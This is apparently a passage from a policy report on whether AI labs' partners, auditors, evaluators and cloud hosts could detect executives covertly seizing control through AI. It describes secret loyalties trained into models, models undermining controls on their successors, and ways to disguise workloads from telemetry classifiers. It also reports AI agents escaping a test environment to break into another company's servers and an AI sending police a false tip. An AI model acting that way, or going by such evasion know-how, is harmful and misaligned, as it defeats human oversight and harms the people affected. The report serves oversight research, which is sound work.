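The CMA's three decisions name the companies, although they too contain many redactions. Microsoft had regular contact with OpenAI's senior management, and OpenAI had to disclose certain information to Microsoft, but OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it.

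Google was less involved in Anthropic's decisions. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google had no board representation. Like some other investors, it could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The two companies were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters in their computing and distribution agreements. This contact would help Google notice a technical problem but give it little reason to ask who was using an unreleased model.

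Google's consultation rights were in a side letter, a separate agreement between the two companies. The first version dated from October 2022, but the CMA did not learn of the rights until April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon. Other partners could not safely assume that they knew how much access Google had, or that Google would notice what they had missed.

Amazon could consult with Anthropic's management, advise it and raise concerns about significant business issues, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The right to raise concerns would be most useful once Amazon suspected something. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Anthropic had to notify Amazon first of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. That purpose suggests the requirement was meant for a sale of the company. Executives who used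 AI to take control without buying shares might not trigger the requirement, and they could be responsible for sending the notice.

### Access in 2026

Microsoft still has the most extensive publicly known rights to a lab's technology. Its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which Microsoft (2025) summarised when OpenAI restructured, gives it rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. These rights cover models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people.

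The same agreement gave Microsoft separate rights to OpenAI's research, defined as the confidential methods used to develop its models and systems. Research included models meant only for internal deployment, which a partner worried about exclusive access would most want to know about. But these rights were due to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft could therefore lose them just as OpenAI's internal models became powerful enough to make a covert seizure more feasible.

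Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement did not mention research, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has research rights. Microsoft kept its 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

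Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology does not necessarily let it see how OpenAI uses that technology. With a copy of a model's weights, Microsoft could run deeper tests for a secret loyalty than ordinary customers, who see only the model's answers. But it could test only the copy it received, and the loyalty might exist only in a model that stayed inside the lab. The licence would probably not cover logs of what executives asked OpenAI's models to do, since these are neither products nor methods for developing models.

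Microsoft is not known to have regained a board seat or an observer. OpenAI's commercial board has a non-voting observer, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose role Stokel-Walker describes. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, in September 2026. The foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors, so an observer who reports back to it may have more influence than an outside investor's observer. But Christiano does not represent a partner and has no duty to warn one.

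Neither Amazon nor Google is known to have a director or observer at Anthropic. A financial investor did get a seat when Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital joined the board in 2023, after Spark led a funding round. A venture capitalist on the board can ask questions as a director but doesn't have Amazon's and Google's data center measurements to check the answers against.

Anthropic's listing also affects what it can tell its large shareholders privately. SEC rules generally require a listed company that shares important information with selected shareholders to publish it too, unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential. Shareholders who agree cannot lawfully trade on what they learn until it is public. The rules still allow Anthropic to discuss chips and software with its hosts as part of its ordinary business.

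### Directors and engineers compared

The table gives a rough judgement of how a director, an observer and an embedded engineer might come across the traces of a covert seizure described earlier.

| Possible trace | Director | Observer | Embedded engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing moved to internal use | Can ask for a breakdown by project | Sees it only if board papers include it | May find fewer chips available for their own work |
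| Models withheld from release | Can ask for a list | Depends on what management reports | May hear of one from colleagues or work on it |
| Fewer staff with access to the best models | Can ask who has access and why | Unlikely to see it | May lose access or notice that colleagues have |
| Unexplained departures | Can speak to the person leaving | Usually hears only about senior staff | Often hears early, but may not know the reason |
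| A loyalty trained into a model | Could order an investigation | Almost no chance | Possible only if they work on training or testing |

A director has the most authority but has to know what to ask for. If a board meets once a quarter, a change that starts at a random time will start about 46 days before the next meeting on average, and the board papers, most of which management writes, may not mention it even then. A director can ask for the records behind the papers, but someone at the lab has to produce them, and a director without technical help might not notice that some were missing.

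Embedded engineers may see a change on the day it happens. They might notice a training cluster that is busy when nothing is scheduled, or a colleague's project that has a new name and a closed access list. But the lab decides which teams they join, and it mostly needs their help with chips, speed and reliability, so they would have little reason to see the data used to shape a model's loyalties. As AI agents take over more of this engineering, a lab may also need fewer embedded engineers.

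Confidentiality is a further obstacle. An embedded engineer may be allowed to use what they learn only for the joint project, and the host may keep them apart from its own model developers. An engineer who noticed something strange might not know whether they could tell their own employer. Even if they told a manager or lawyer at the host, that person might think it was ordinary secrecy and not pass it on to anyone who could decide on withdrawal. Some of the host's employees would then have the information, but the people in charge would have no well-founded suspicion.

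A director and an engineer could make up for each other's weaknesses, since the engineer could notice that access had changed and the director could ask why. The partner would need people in both roles at the same lab, and they would have to be allowed to talk to each other. None of Microsoft, Amazon or Google is publicly known to have both a director and an embedded engineer at one lab.

### The antitrust objection to closer access

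Like Google, Microsoft builds models that compete with those of the lab it invested in. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (November 2026) announced more of them. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, generally bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. In a January 2025 filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the FTC and the US Justice Department argued that companies could not use board observers to get around this ban.

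There are good reasons for legal caution. The FTC staff warned that hosts could use a lab's confidential data and methods to build competing products, and one company's document described a risk of hosts "cloning" their partners' research. A host that knew a lab's prices and release dates could also compete less aggressively, which would harm customers even if the host had requested the information for safety reasons.

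UK merger law gives partners that want to avoid a review another reason to limit their access to the lab. The CMA said in its Amazon decision that rights to consult and advise can contribute to a finding of "material influence", the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under merger review. In the Microsoft case, it treated the loss of the observer seat as one sign that Microsoft's influence had limits.

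However, neither regulator concluded that close access was unlawful in itself. The CMA found it had no jurisdiction to review any of the three partnerships in their current form, and the FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. In Google's case, the CMA gave some weight to other investors having the same or similar consultation rights. This suggests a right to safety information might raise fewer concerns if many investors shared it.

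Partners could also ask for less sensitive information, since they would not need prices, release dates or training methods to judge the risk of a covert seizure. They would mainly need to know who can use the most capable internal models, how much computing each internal project receives, and whether anyone can bypass the lab's monitoring. The lab could give this information to a small team at the partner, separate from the staff who build rival products, or to an independent observer chosen jointly by several partners.

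An independent observer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but the partners would depend on that person's judgement. If the observer warned them but could not show them the evidence, a host would have to decide whether to cut off one of its largest customers on the observer's word alone.

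## What audits and outside evaluators can inspect

Auditors and evaluators can examine records that a lab does not give its partners, and they are supposed to be independent of its management. Accountants audit the lab's annual accounts. Lenders, lessors and partners with a claim on the lab's revenue can check what it owes them. Cloud hosts can investigate suspected breaches of their acceptable-use policies. Safety evaluators test models and examine how the lab handles them.

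| Inspection | Who can start it | What it opens | Notice to the lab | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | The lab's board, usually because a law or contract requires it | Accounts and the records behind them | Months | The board in detail; shareholders get a short opinion |
| Audit under a loan, lease or revenue share | The lender, lessor or partner | Records of payments, or the leased equipment | Usually days or weeks | Whoever asked for it |
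| Acceptable-use investigation | The host | What the host may lawfully see, plus the lab's answers | None until the host asks questions | The host |
| Safety evaluation | Usually the lab | Models, test results and staff, within agreed limits | The lab negotiates the terms beforehand | The lab, then the public after any redactions |

Only the host can begin without the lab's knowledge, and its contract may stop it from looking at anything useful.

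### The annual audit

Every listed US company must hire an independent accounting firm to audit its annual accounts. A committee of independent directors chooses the firm, and the company pays it. The auditors sample transactions, confirm balances with other companies and test whether the accounts are accurate in all material respects. They review quarterly accounts much more lightly. They don't have to give an opinion on a newly listed company's financial controls in its first annual report, so Anthropic's report for 2026 might not include such an opinion.

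In the earlier example, a lab moved $62.5 million of computing a month, or $750 million a year, from customers to an internal project. Auditors of a loss-making company often treat an error of about 1% of revenue as material, which for this lab would be roughly $310 million. The project is large enough to interest an auditor, but recording it as research would not be an error. The audit would be more likely to expose the project if the lab had recorded it as a cost of serving customers.

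US law gives auditors of listed companies a duty that could matter in a covert seizure. If they find signs of an illegal act, they must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. If the act materially affects the accounts and the company does not deal with it, the matter can go to the SEC within days. Lenders, hosts and safety evaluators have no comparable general duty. But an auditor reviewing invoices and contracts is unlikely to see what an executive asked an internal model to do.

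A change of auditor can also be a warning, but the change alone reveals little because companies often switch for ordinary reasons before a listing. Rijo notes that the exhibits to Anthropic's registration statement include a letter from its former auditor. SEC rules require a company to disclose certain disagreements with a former auditor, and the auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's description.

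### Loans, leases and revenue shares

A partner with a financial claim on a lab may negotiate an audit clause, which lets the partner, or someone it appoints, inspect the lab's records or systems. A typical revenue-share clause allows one audit a year, with about 30 days' notice. An independent accountant examines the sales records under a confidentiality agreement and tells the partner whether the lab paid the right amount.

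If the lab in the example paid a partner 20% of its revenue, moving the computing would cut the partner's monthly payment from $520 million to $494 million. The partner might ask why, and the accountant would confirm that the amount was correct, because the lab's sales had fallen.

Lenders usually have wider rights. Under a typical US credit agreement, they receive regular financial statements and a certificate from a finance officer that the borrower has kept to the terms. They can visit the company, examine its books and question its officers on reasonable notice, often only once a year unless the borrower defaults. A company that leases out equipment can usually check its location and condition. For AI chips, that check would confirm that the lab still has them but would not show what they are running.

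Anthropic's exhibits include a credit agreement and a chip lease, so its lenders and lessor probably have some rights of this kind. Redactions often hide the figures that a lender would check Anthropic's performance against. They also cover some of the prices at which debt converts into shares.

These agreements are designed to protect against financial loss, as Broadcom's financing shows. Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes as rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. The higher rate compensates Broadcom for a greater risk of losing money, but it wouldn't help Broadcom find out who was using the chips.

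### What a host may investigate

Audit rights in cloud contracts mostly let the customer check the host, because the customer is handing over its data and wants proof that the host will protect it. EU data-protection law also requires companies that process personal data for a customer to let that customer audit them. Hosts commonly meet these demands by hiring an auditor to report on their security and sharing the report with customers.

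A cloud host's main right to investigate a customer comes from its acceptable-use policy. Amazon's standard policy lets the company investigate any suspected violation and disable the content or resources involved. At CoreWeave, a cloud host that specialises in AI, the standard policy applies as soon as a customer creates an account. But a large lab can negotiate different terms.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which both chief executives signed in May 2025, is one of the few such contracts on public file. Under the agreement, OpenAI can ask for information about CoreWeave's security standards. It can also test CoreWeave's systems by trying to break into them, as long as it gives CoreWeave the results.

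CoreWeave has no matching right to inspect OpenAI. It may not access, intercept or use data OpenAI stores or creates on the machines, except where a law or legal demand requires it. Even then, CoreWeave must first give OpenAI written notice and help it seek a court order to keep the information confidential. CoreWeave may collect statistics on its own performance, such as error rates and how much capacity is in use, but these must not reveal OpenAI's data.

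OpenAI has to follow CoreWeave's acceptable-use policy, but breaking it has unusually limited consequences. CoreWeave cannot end the contract if OpenAI violates the policy or uses the service unlawfully. Its only remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers CoreWeave's losses from certain third-party claims. The contract also limits suspension mostly to legal orders, outages and unpaid bills. CoreWeave therefore has little reason to investigate, because it could not examine the data and proof of a violation would not let it stop supplying OpenAI.

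The filed copy omits the limits on liability, the time each side has to correct a breach, and the list of claims the indemnity covers. It names the acceptable-use policy as an exhibit but does not include it, so the public cannot tell from the filing which uses CoreWeave prohibited.

The contract requires OpenAI to give CoreWeave one early warning, a written notice if it expects to be unable to pay its fees within the next four months. CoreWeave negotiated this protection because it could lose a lot of money if OpenAI failed. CoreWeave has no similar right to be told if the computing power is misused.

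This is only one contract, and other hosts may have kept more power. CoreWeave also attached an acceptable-use policy to its agreement with Meta. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are much larger than CoreWeave and may have bargained harder with the labs they serve. Still, the OpenAI contract shows that a host can supply a frontier lab without any practical right to investigate how the lab uses the chips.

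### Evaluators inside the labs

Safety evaluators get much closer to a lab's work. Until recently they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise during internal deployment. For example, a model might tamper with its successor's training there. Many risks also depend on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

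In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators closer access. Apollo Research points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

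METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on AI use, staff numbers and the computing used for training. METR took no payment from the company but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

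METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. This is much better evidence about an AI workforce than a partner could get from accounts or sales figures. But these estimates measure how much work AI does, and they could be the same whether or not a lab's leaders were misusing that workforce.

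Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason applies to Google, which is also an AI developer. METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

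Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. He welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access.

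Two of the evaluators have published their plans. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will work inside OpenAI. They will study models during training, testing and internal deployment, and may publicly explain the limits on their work.

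Transluce's six-week project covered less than an eighth of a year, and a problem that began the week after it ended would have gone unexamined by outside evaluators until another one came. Publication adds further delay. METR's report appeared on 5 November, 85 days after its work at Anthropic began, so a partner relying on the report could have waited almost three months to learn of something METR saw on the first day.

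### Whether evaluators look for misuse by leaders

None of these three projects is designed to investigate a lab's leaders. Apollo Research's project comes closest to addressing secret loyalties, since it examines whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. A model would be doing this if it passed on a loyalty against the wishes of the staff training its successor. But an executive could also plant a loyalty through the training data, and the model would then be learning what the lab had trained it to do.

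Embedded evaluators are closer than any partner to the training records and logs that might reveal such a loyalty. But they would need the lab's permission to look at them, and that permission might have to come from the lab's leaders.

Regular independent audits could reduce this dependence. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose that outside experts with secure access to confidential information check labs' safety and security claims. Their four levels of assurance range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the lab tries to deceive the auditor. Detecting a covert seizure would require something close to the top level, because the people supplying the evidence might be lying. None of the published projects at OpenAI and Anthropic is continuous in this sense.

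Investors could make such an audit a condition of further funding and ask to see the findings. For now, they mostly read the same public reports as everyone else. They cannot easily conduct such an audit themselves, because Anthropic's independence standards rule out evaluators that own shares in the company, as Amazon and Google do.

The main US agreement on audits also leaves investors out, and no public authority receives the audit reports. On 29 September 2026, executives from the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment encourages each company to hire an external auditor, who would report to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained that this committee is the company's own board.

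A board can dismiss an executive, so it makes sense to report misconduct to it. But at Anthropic the chief executive is a director and the president chairs the board, according to the company's registration statement. A report about either of them could reach them unless the independent directors received it separately. Microsoft's and Google's chief executives both attended the White House event, but attending did not give their companies a right to read another company's audit. A partner without a director at the lab would have to rely on the board to pass on a warning.

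The government has since become stricter about incidents. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, the White House told companies that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". This could reveal more accidents, but it is less likely to expose an executive secretly preparing to misuse a model, since there may be no incident to report until the attempt is well advanced.

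### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on the lab's staff to find and explain records. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, its technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. METR published its report in late August 2026. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety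 team members*).

Korbak gave a different account, saying OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, adds that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak made every effort to follow the rules as they stood.

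The other two cases have less to do with METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to the letter.

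The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not disclose, and a lab has to protect confidential information even when it is working with an evaluator. Either way, OpenAI decided what its employees could tell METR and could dismiss someone it believed had exceeded those limits. Other employees might reasonably become more cautious, especially if they did not know exactly what they were allowed to share.

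The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or narrow evaluators' access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four evaluators in the November agreements. The access was narrower than Altman had promised, though nothing public shows that the dismissals were the reason. A partner will be able to read METR's findings in its next report on OpenAI, but the report will probably omit anything an employee decided was too risky to mention.

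## What a cloud host can measure

A cloud host can learn some things about a lab from telemetry, the measurements that the host's meters, switches and chips collect automatically, such as power draw, network traffic and hardware errors. As long as the host controls that equipment, it depends on the lab's staff much less than auditors and evaluators do.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) examined what hosts collect, using privacy policies and interviews with large and small providers. It concluded that hosts already had the data to estimate how much computing a customer does, and probably enough to tell a large training run from other work. Hosts did not collect customers' code, data or training settings, and had designed their services so that they normally couldn't.

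### What hosts record

The host's earliest record is the lab's order, which has to specify which chips the lab wants, how many, for how long, and how fast the connections between them should be. A request for tens of thousands of chips on one fast network suggests a large training run. The host then records which machines the lab has and for how many hours. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and by the time gives an upper limit on the lab's computing, which Heim and colleagues call the theoretical compute budget. A lab can hardly falsify this figure, because the host assigned the machines itself. But the lab decides how to use the machines, and the same figure could reflect one large training run, many small ones or a month of serving customers.

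Hosts also meter electricity, often at several levels. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes readings from cloud data centers for single chips, servers, and whole racks or rows. A project that fills a few rows might be noticeable in the readings for those rows but not in the building's total. Cooling records mostly confirm the power readings, since nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, but air and water temperatures change too slowly to show second-to-second changes.

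Nvidia's chips also produce readings of how busy they are, how much memory they are using, their power draw, temperature and speed, and the data passing in and out. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that collecting these readings once a second does not noticeably slow the customer's work. A host that runs the underlying software can read them directly, but if the lab rents whole machines and installs its own software, the host may have to rely on the lab to pass them on.

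Utilization is easy to misread, even for a company looking at its own chips, because a chip can be busy all day and still do a small fraction of the calculations it is capable of. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* cites a report that xAI, the AI lab that SpaceX owns, was using only 11% of its chips' potential. It was unclear how much of the shortfall came from low demand and how much from inefficient use.

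Technicians who replace failed parts might also learn which machines belong to the same job by seeing which others stall, although they would not learn what the job was for. In a large training run, every step waits for the slowest chip, so one faulty machine can hold up thousands of others. A service that answers customers' requests can usually send them to another machine when one fails.

The host's switches count the data moving between machines and in and out of the building. Heavy traffic between two machines suggests they are working on the same task, even if the host cannot tell what the task is. Encryption hides what a message contains but usually not its size, timing or destination.

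Outgoing text takes up very little of this traffic. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a two-chip server, which produced up to 1,494 tokens (fragments of words) a second, or about 6 kilobytes at roughly four bytes a token. A copy of the model's weights would take up 54 gigabytes, as much as the server's text output over more than 100 days. A host would therefore notice the transfer of a model much more easily than its text output. But labs copy weights between sites whenever they update a service, so a large transfer is not suspicious by itself.

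Storage grows in large steps during a training run, which saves a copy of the model at intervals in case something fails. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and a copy that can resume training takes several times more. Serving a model mostly adds records of requests, at a rate that follows demand.

Access logs show who signed in to the host's control system, when, from which network address, and what they changed. Researchers at a large lab usually start jobs through the lab's own scheduling software, which runs on the rented machines, so the host may see a few administrators' accounts but not those of the people who launch jobs.

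Support requests are the only one of these records in which the lab explains what it is trying to do. The FTC staff found that labs met regularly with their hosts to resolve problems blocking the labs' work. An engineer asking for help might mention a project's name, its deadline or the kind of model involved. But even a large project would generate no requests if it ran smoothly.

### Shared clouds, whole buildings and resold models

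How much of this information a host receives depends on what it sells. The table shows what hosts usually receive, though a contract can change any of it.

| Record | Shared cloud | Whole building for one lab | Model sold on the host's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and bills | Itemised by machine and hour | Often a fixed fee for the capacity | Itemised by end customer |
| Power and cooling | The host must separate the lab from other tenants | The building's total is the lab's total | Part of the host's own load |
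| Chip readings | Usually available | Available if the host runs the machines | Available |
| Traffic | Counted for each account | Everything that enters or leaves the site | Each customer's requests and answers |
| Storage | Metered for each account | May show only as demand for more disks | The host stores the model and any retained text |
| Logs and support | Use of the host's services | Mostly repairs, visits and administrators | End customers' accounts and questions |

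In a shared cloud, the host has an itemised bill for each customer and can compare a lab's behaviour with that of thousands of others. But the lab's work may be scattered among theirs, and the building's power meter records only the combined use of all customers.

When one customer leases a whole data center, the host can attribute all of the building's power use to that customer. Anthropic took the entire capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which Axios put at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts, so the site's total power use is unusually easy to interpret. The bill is less informative than in a shared cloud, because Anthropic owes the same amount whether the chips serve customers, train a model or do nothing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the full fee as $1.25 billion a month, and SpaceX's filing, quoted by the software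 developer Simon Willison (2026), shows that the fee covers capacity at both Colossus sites.

Hosts see most when they sell a lab's models on their own platforms. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs the models in accounts that the labs cannot enter, according to its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all requests to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and their answers for up to 30 days so that software can check them for abuse. Some customers are temporarily exempt. AWS staff may read what the software flags. For most OpenAI models on the platform, AWS keeps only flagged traffic. Some labs make human review a condition of letting AWS offer their models, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

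This monitoring comes far closer to reading content than anything a host does for a lab that rents bare chips. But AWS is monitoring the lab's customers. An unreleased model would not be on the platform, and a lab executive with access to one could use it without going through Amazon. The host would therefore have its best view of customer activity, which would matter least in a covert seizure.

### How training, serving and agent work differ

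Training has the most distinctive power pattern because thousands of chips work in step, calculating at high power and then exchanging results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power falling by about 30% during each exchange. But *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on equipment for smoothing power swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second when a training step ends, or when a run saves its progress, restarts or hits a fault. An ordinary cloud data center runs millions of small jobs, so its load changes over minutes or hours.

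If one training run covers several sites, their power use may rise and fall together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes that grid operators could recognise this pattern in the data they already collect from substations. If a lab spreads its work over several hosts, a grid operator might notice a connection that no single host could see. Only very large runs would be visible this way, not projects small enough to fit inside one building.

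Hosts also have good reasons to remove the pattern, since sudden swings in power can damage equipment and disrupt the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that eliminated the pulses on a large cluster by keeping power steady during training. A host that installs such software can no longer use the pulses on the building's meter to recognise training.

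Serving customers has no comparable rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length, and the software constantly adds new ones to the batch it is working on. Demand rises and falls over the day, but power draw is a poor measure of how much work the chips are doing. When Luo and colleagues raised the load on their server from 1 request a second to 16, its output grew by a factor of 3.7 while its power draw rose by only 16%.

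Luo and colleagues also had an agent work through 50 software tasks one at a time. The two chips together drew about 800 watts while the model generated text and about 150 watts while it paused for the agent to run commands or tests, which kept the server's ordinary processors busy. A host could recognise this pattern on a single machine. It would be much harder with thousands of agents, because the chips could work on some agents' requests while others ran tests, and the power would level out until it looked like ordinary serving.

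Network traffic helps a host distinguish between training, serving customers, and running agents for the lab itself. Training sends enormous amounts of data between chips and little to the outside world. Serving exchanges small messages with many outside addresses. Agents working for the lab send data back and forth between the model and the machines where they run code, and most of that data may never leave the lab's own network. This lack of outside traffic is one of the few physical differences between internal deployment and serving customers, but it is an unreliable sign because a lab may route customers' requests through its own servers first. The host would then see the same addresses in both cases.

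Most large sites do several kinds of work at once. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a data center where serving gets chips first and other jobs use what is left. Mixing these jobs smooths total power demand, though some rapid changes remain. A host that measures only the total can therefore infer less about which jobs are running.

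### Experiments in recognising workloads

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the ordinary readings from Nvidia chips are enough to recognise training. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, covering training, serving and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier correctly separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time, using 30 seconds of data. It also worked well on kinds of chip that were not in its training data.

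The classifier did worse when someone tried to disguise the work. The researchers developed 20 families of disguises over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each. By the last round, the person disguising the work could study the previous classifier's inner workings. A retrained classifier recognised between 43% and 87% of those disguised runs when it had not been trained on the particular disguise. Disguises that involved several chips were easier to catch, which suggests that large projects may be easier to detect, but the biggest machines in the experiment had eight chips and a frontier lab uses tens of thousands.

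A 98.2% success rate also leaves many errors at that scale. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training. If a building's 220,000 chips were all serving customers and the host checked each one once, it would get about 6,700 false alarms. The host could reduce that number by checking repeatedly and looking for groups of chips, but the classifier might mistake some kinds of serving for training every time.

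These readings come from the chips themselves, so someone who controls the whole machine could falsify them. A probe outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, using 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Training stood out most when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that serving does not include.

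All of those recordings came from one chip. A host could attach a probe more easily than a government inspector, because the host owns the building and the inspector would need permission to enter it and attach the probe. Cost would be a larger problem than access, because the host would need a probe for each chip or would have to choose which chips to watch without knowing where a hidden project was.

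Kimpson and colleagues instead used one meter for the whole site. Their method tracks the rhythm of training as it speeds up or slows down, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter only had to take two readings a second. Even with the most effective disguise they found, the method caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small training experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

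The data came from a simulation, however, because companies keep measurements of whole sites private. The simulated run also took up 90% of the site's computing load, with the remaining 10% a background split equally between small training runs and fine-tuning. A hidden project with 5% of the chips would be about as large as all the small training runs that the method is designed to ignore.

The three experiments also test whether a host can tell training from serving, which seldom helps a partner worried about a covert seizure at a frontier lab. They were designed for rules that might forbid or limit training, under which detecting it would be evidence of a violation. A frontier lab trains models every day and tells its host so when it orders the chips. Even a perfect classifier would label a hidden training run as training and a hidden workforce of agents as serving. The lab does both every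 day, so neither label would give the host reason for concern.

### Proposals for hosts to identify customers and report large runs

Heim and colleagues proposed that hosts make more use of their records to check on customers, much as banks have to know their customers and report certain transactions. A host would verify the identity of anyone renting enough computing to train a frontier model, and the customer would declare its plans. The host would then compare the declaration with its telemetry and follow up if they did not match. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given what could happen to a customer wrongly reported to a regulator.

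Training is normal at a lab, so a host can't treat it as suspicious in itself. If the lab declared the models it was training, the host could look for undeclared ones. But someone at the lab would still have to write the declaration, and could describe a hidden project as general research. The host could later prove that this was a lie only if it learned the truth some other way.

The US government adopted part of this approach in October 2023. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and owners to report very large clusters. It also directed the Commerce Department to make hosts report foreign customers who trained large models. The department published a draft rule in January 2024, but it concerned foreign customers, so it would not have made a host report on OpenAI or Anthropic. President Trump rescinded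 the order in January 2025.

Congress has since focused on foreign access too. As of January 2026, the Commerce Department did not treat cloud services as exports, so its limits on selling chips to countries such as China did not stop customers there from renting those chips remotely. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a note on a trade-law site. On 30 July, the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress.

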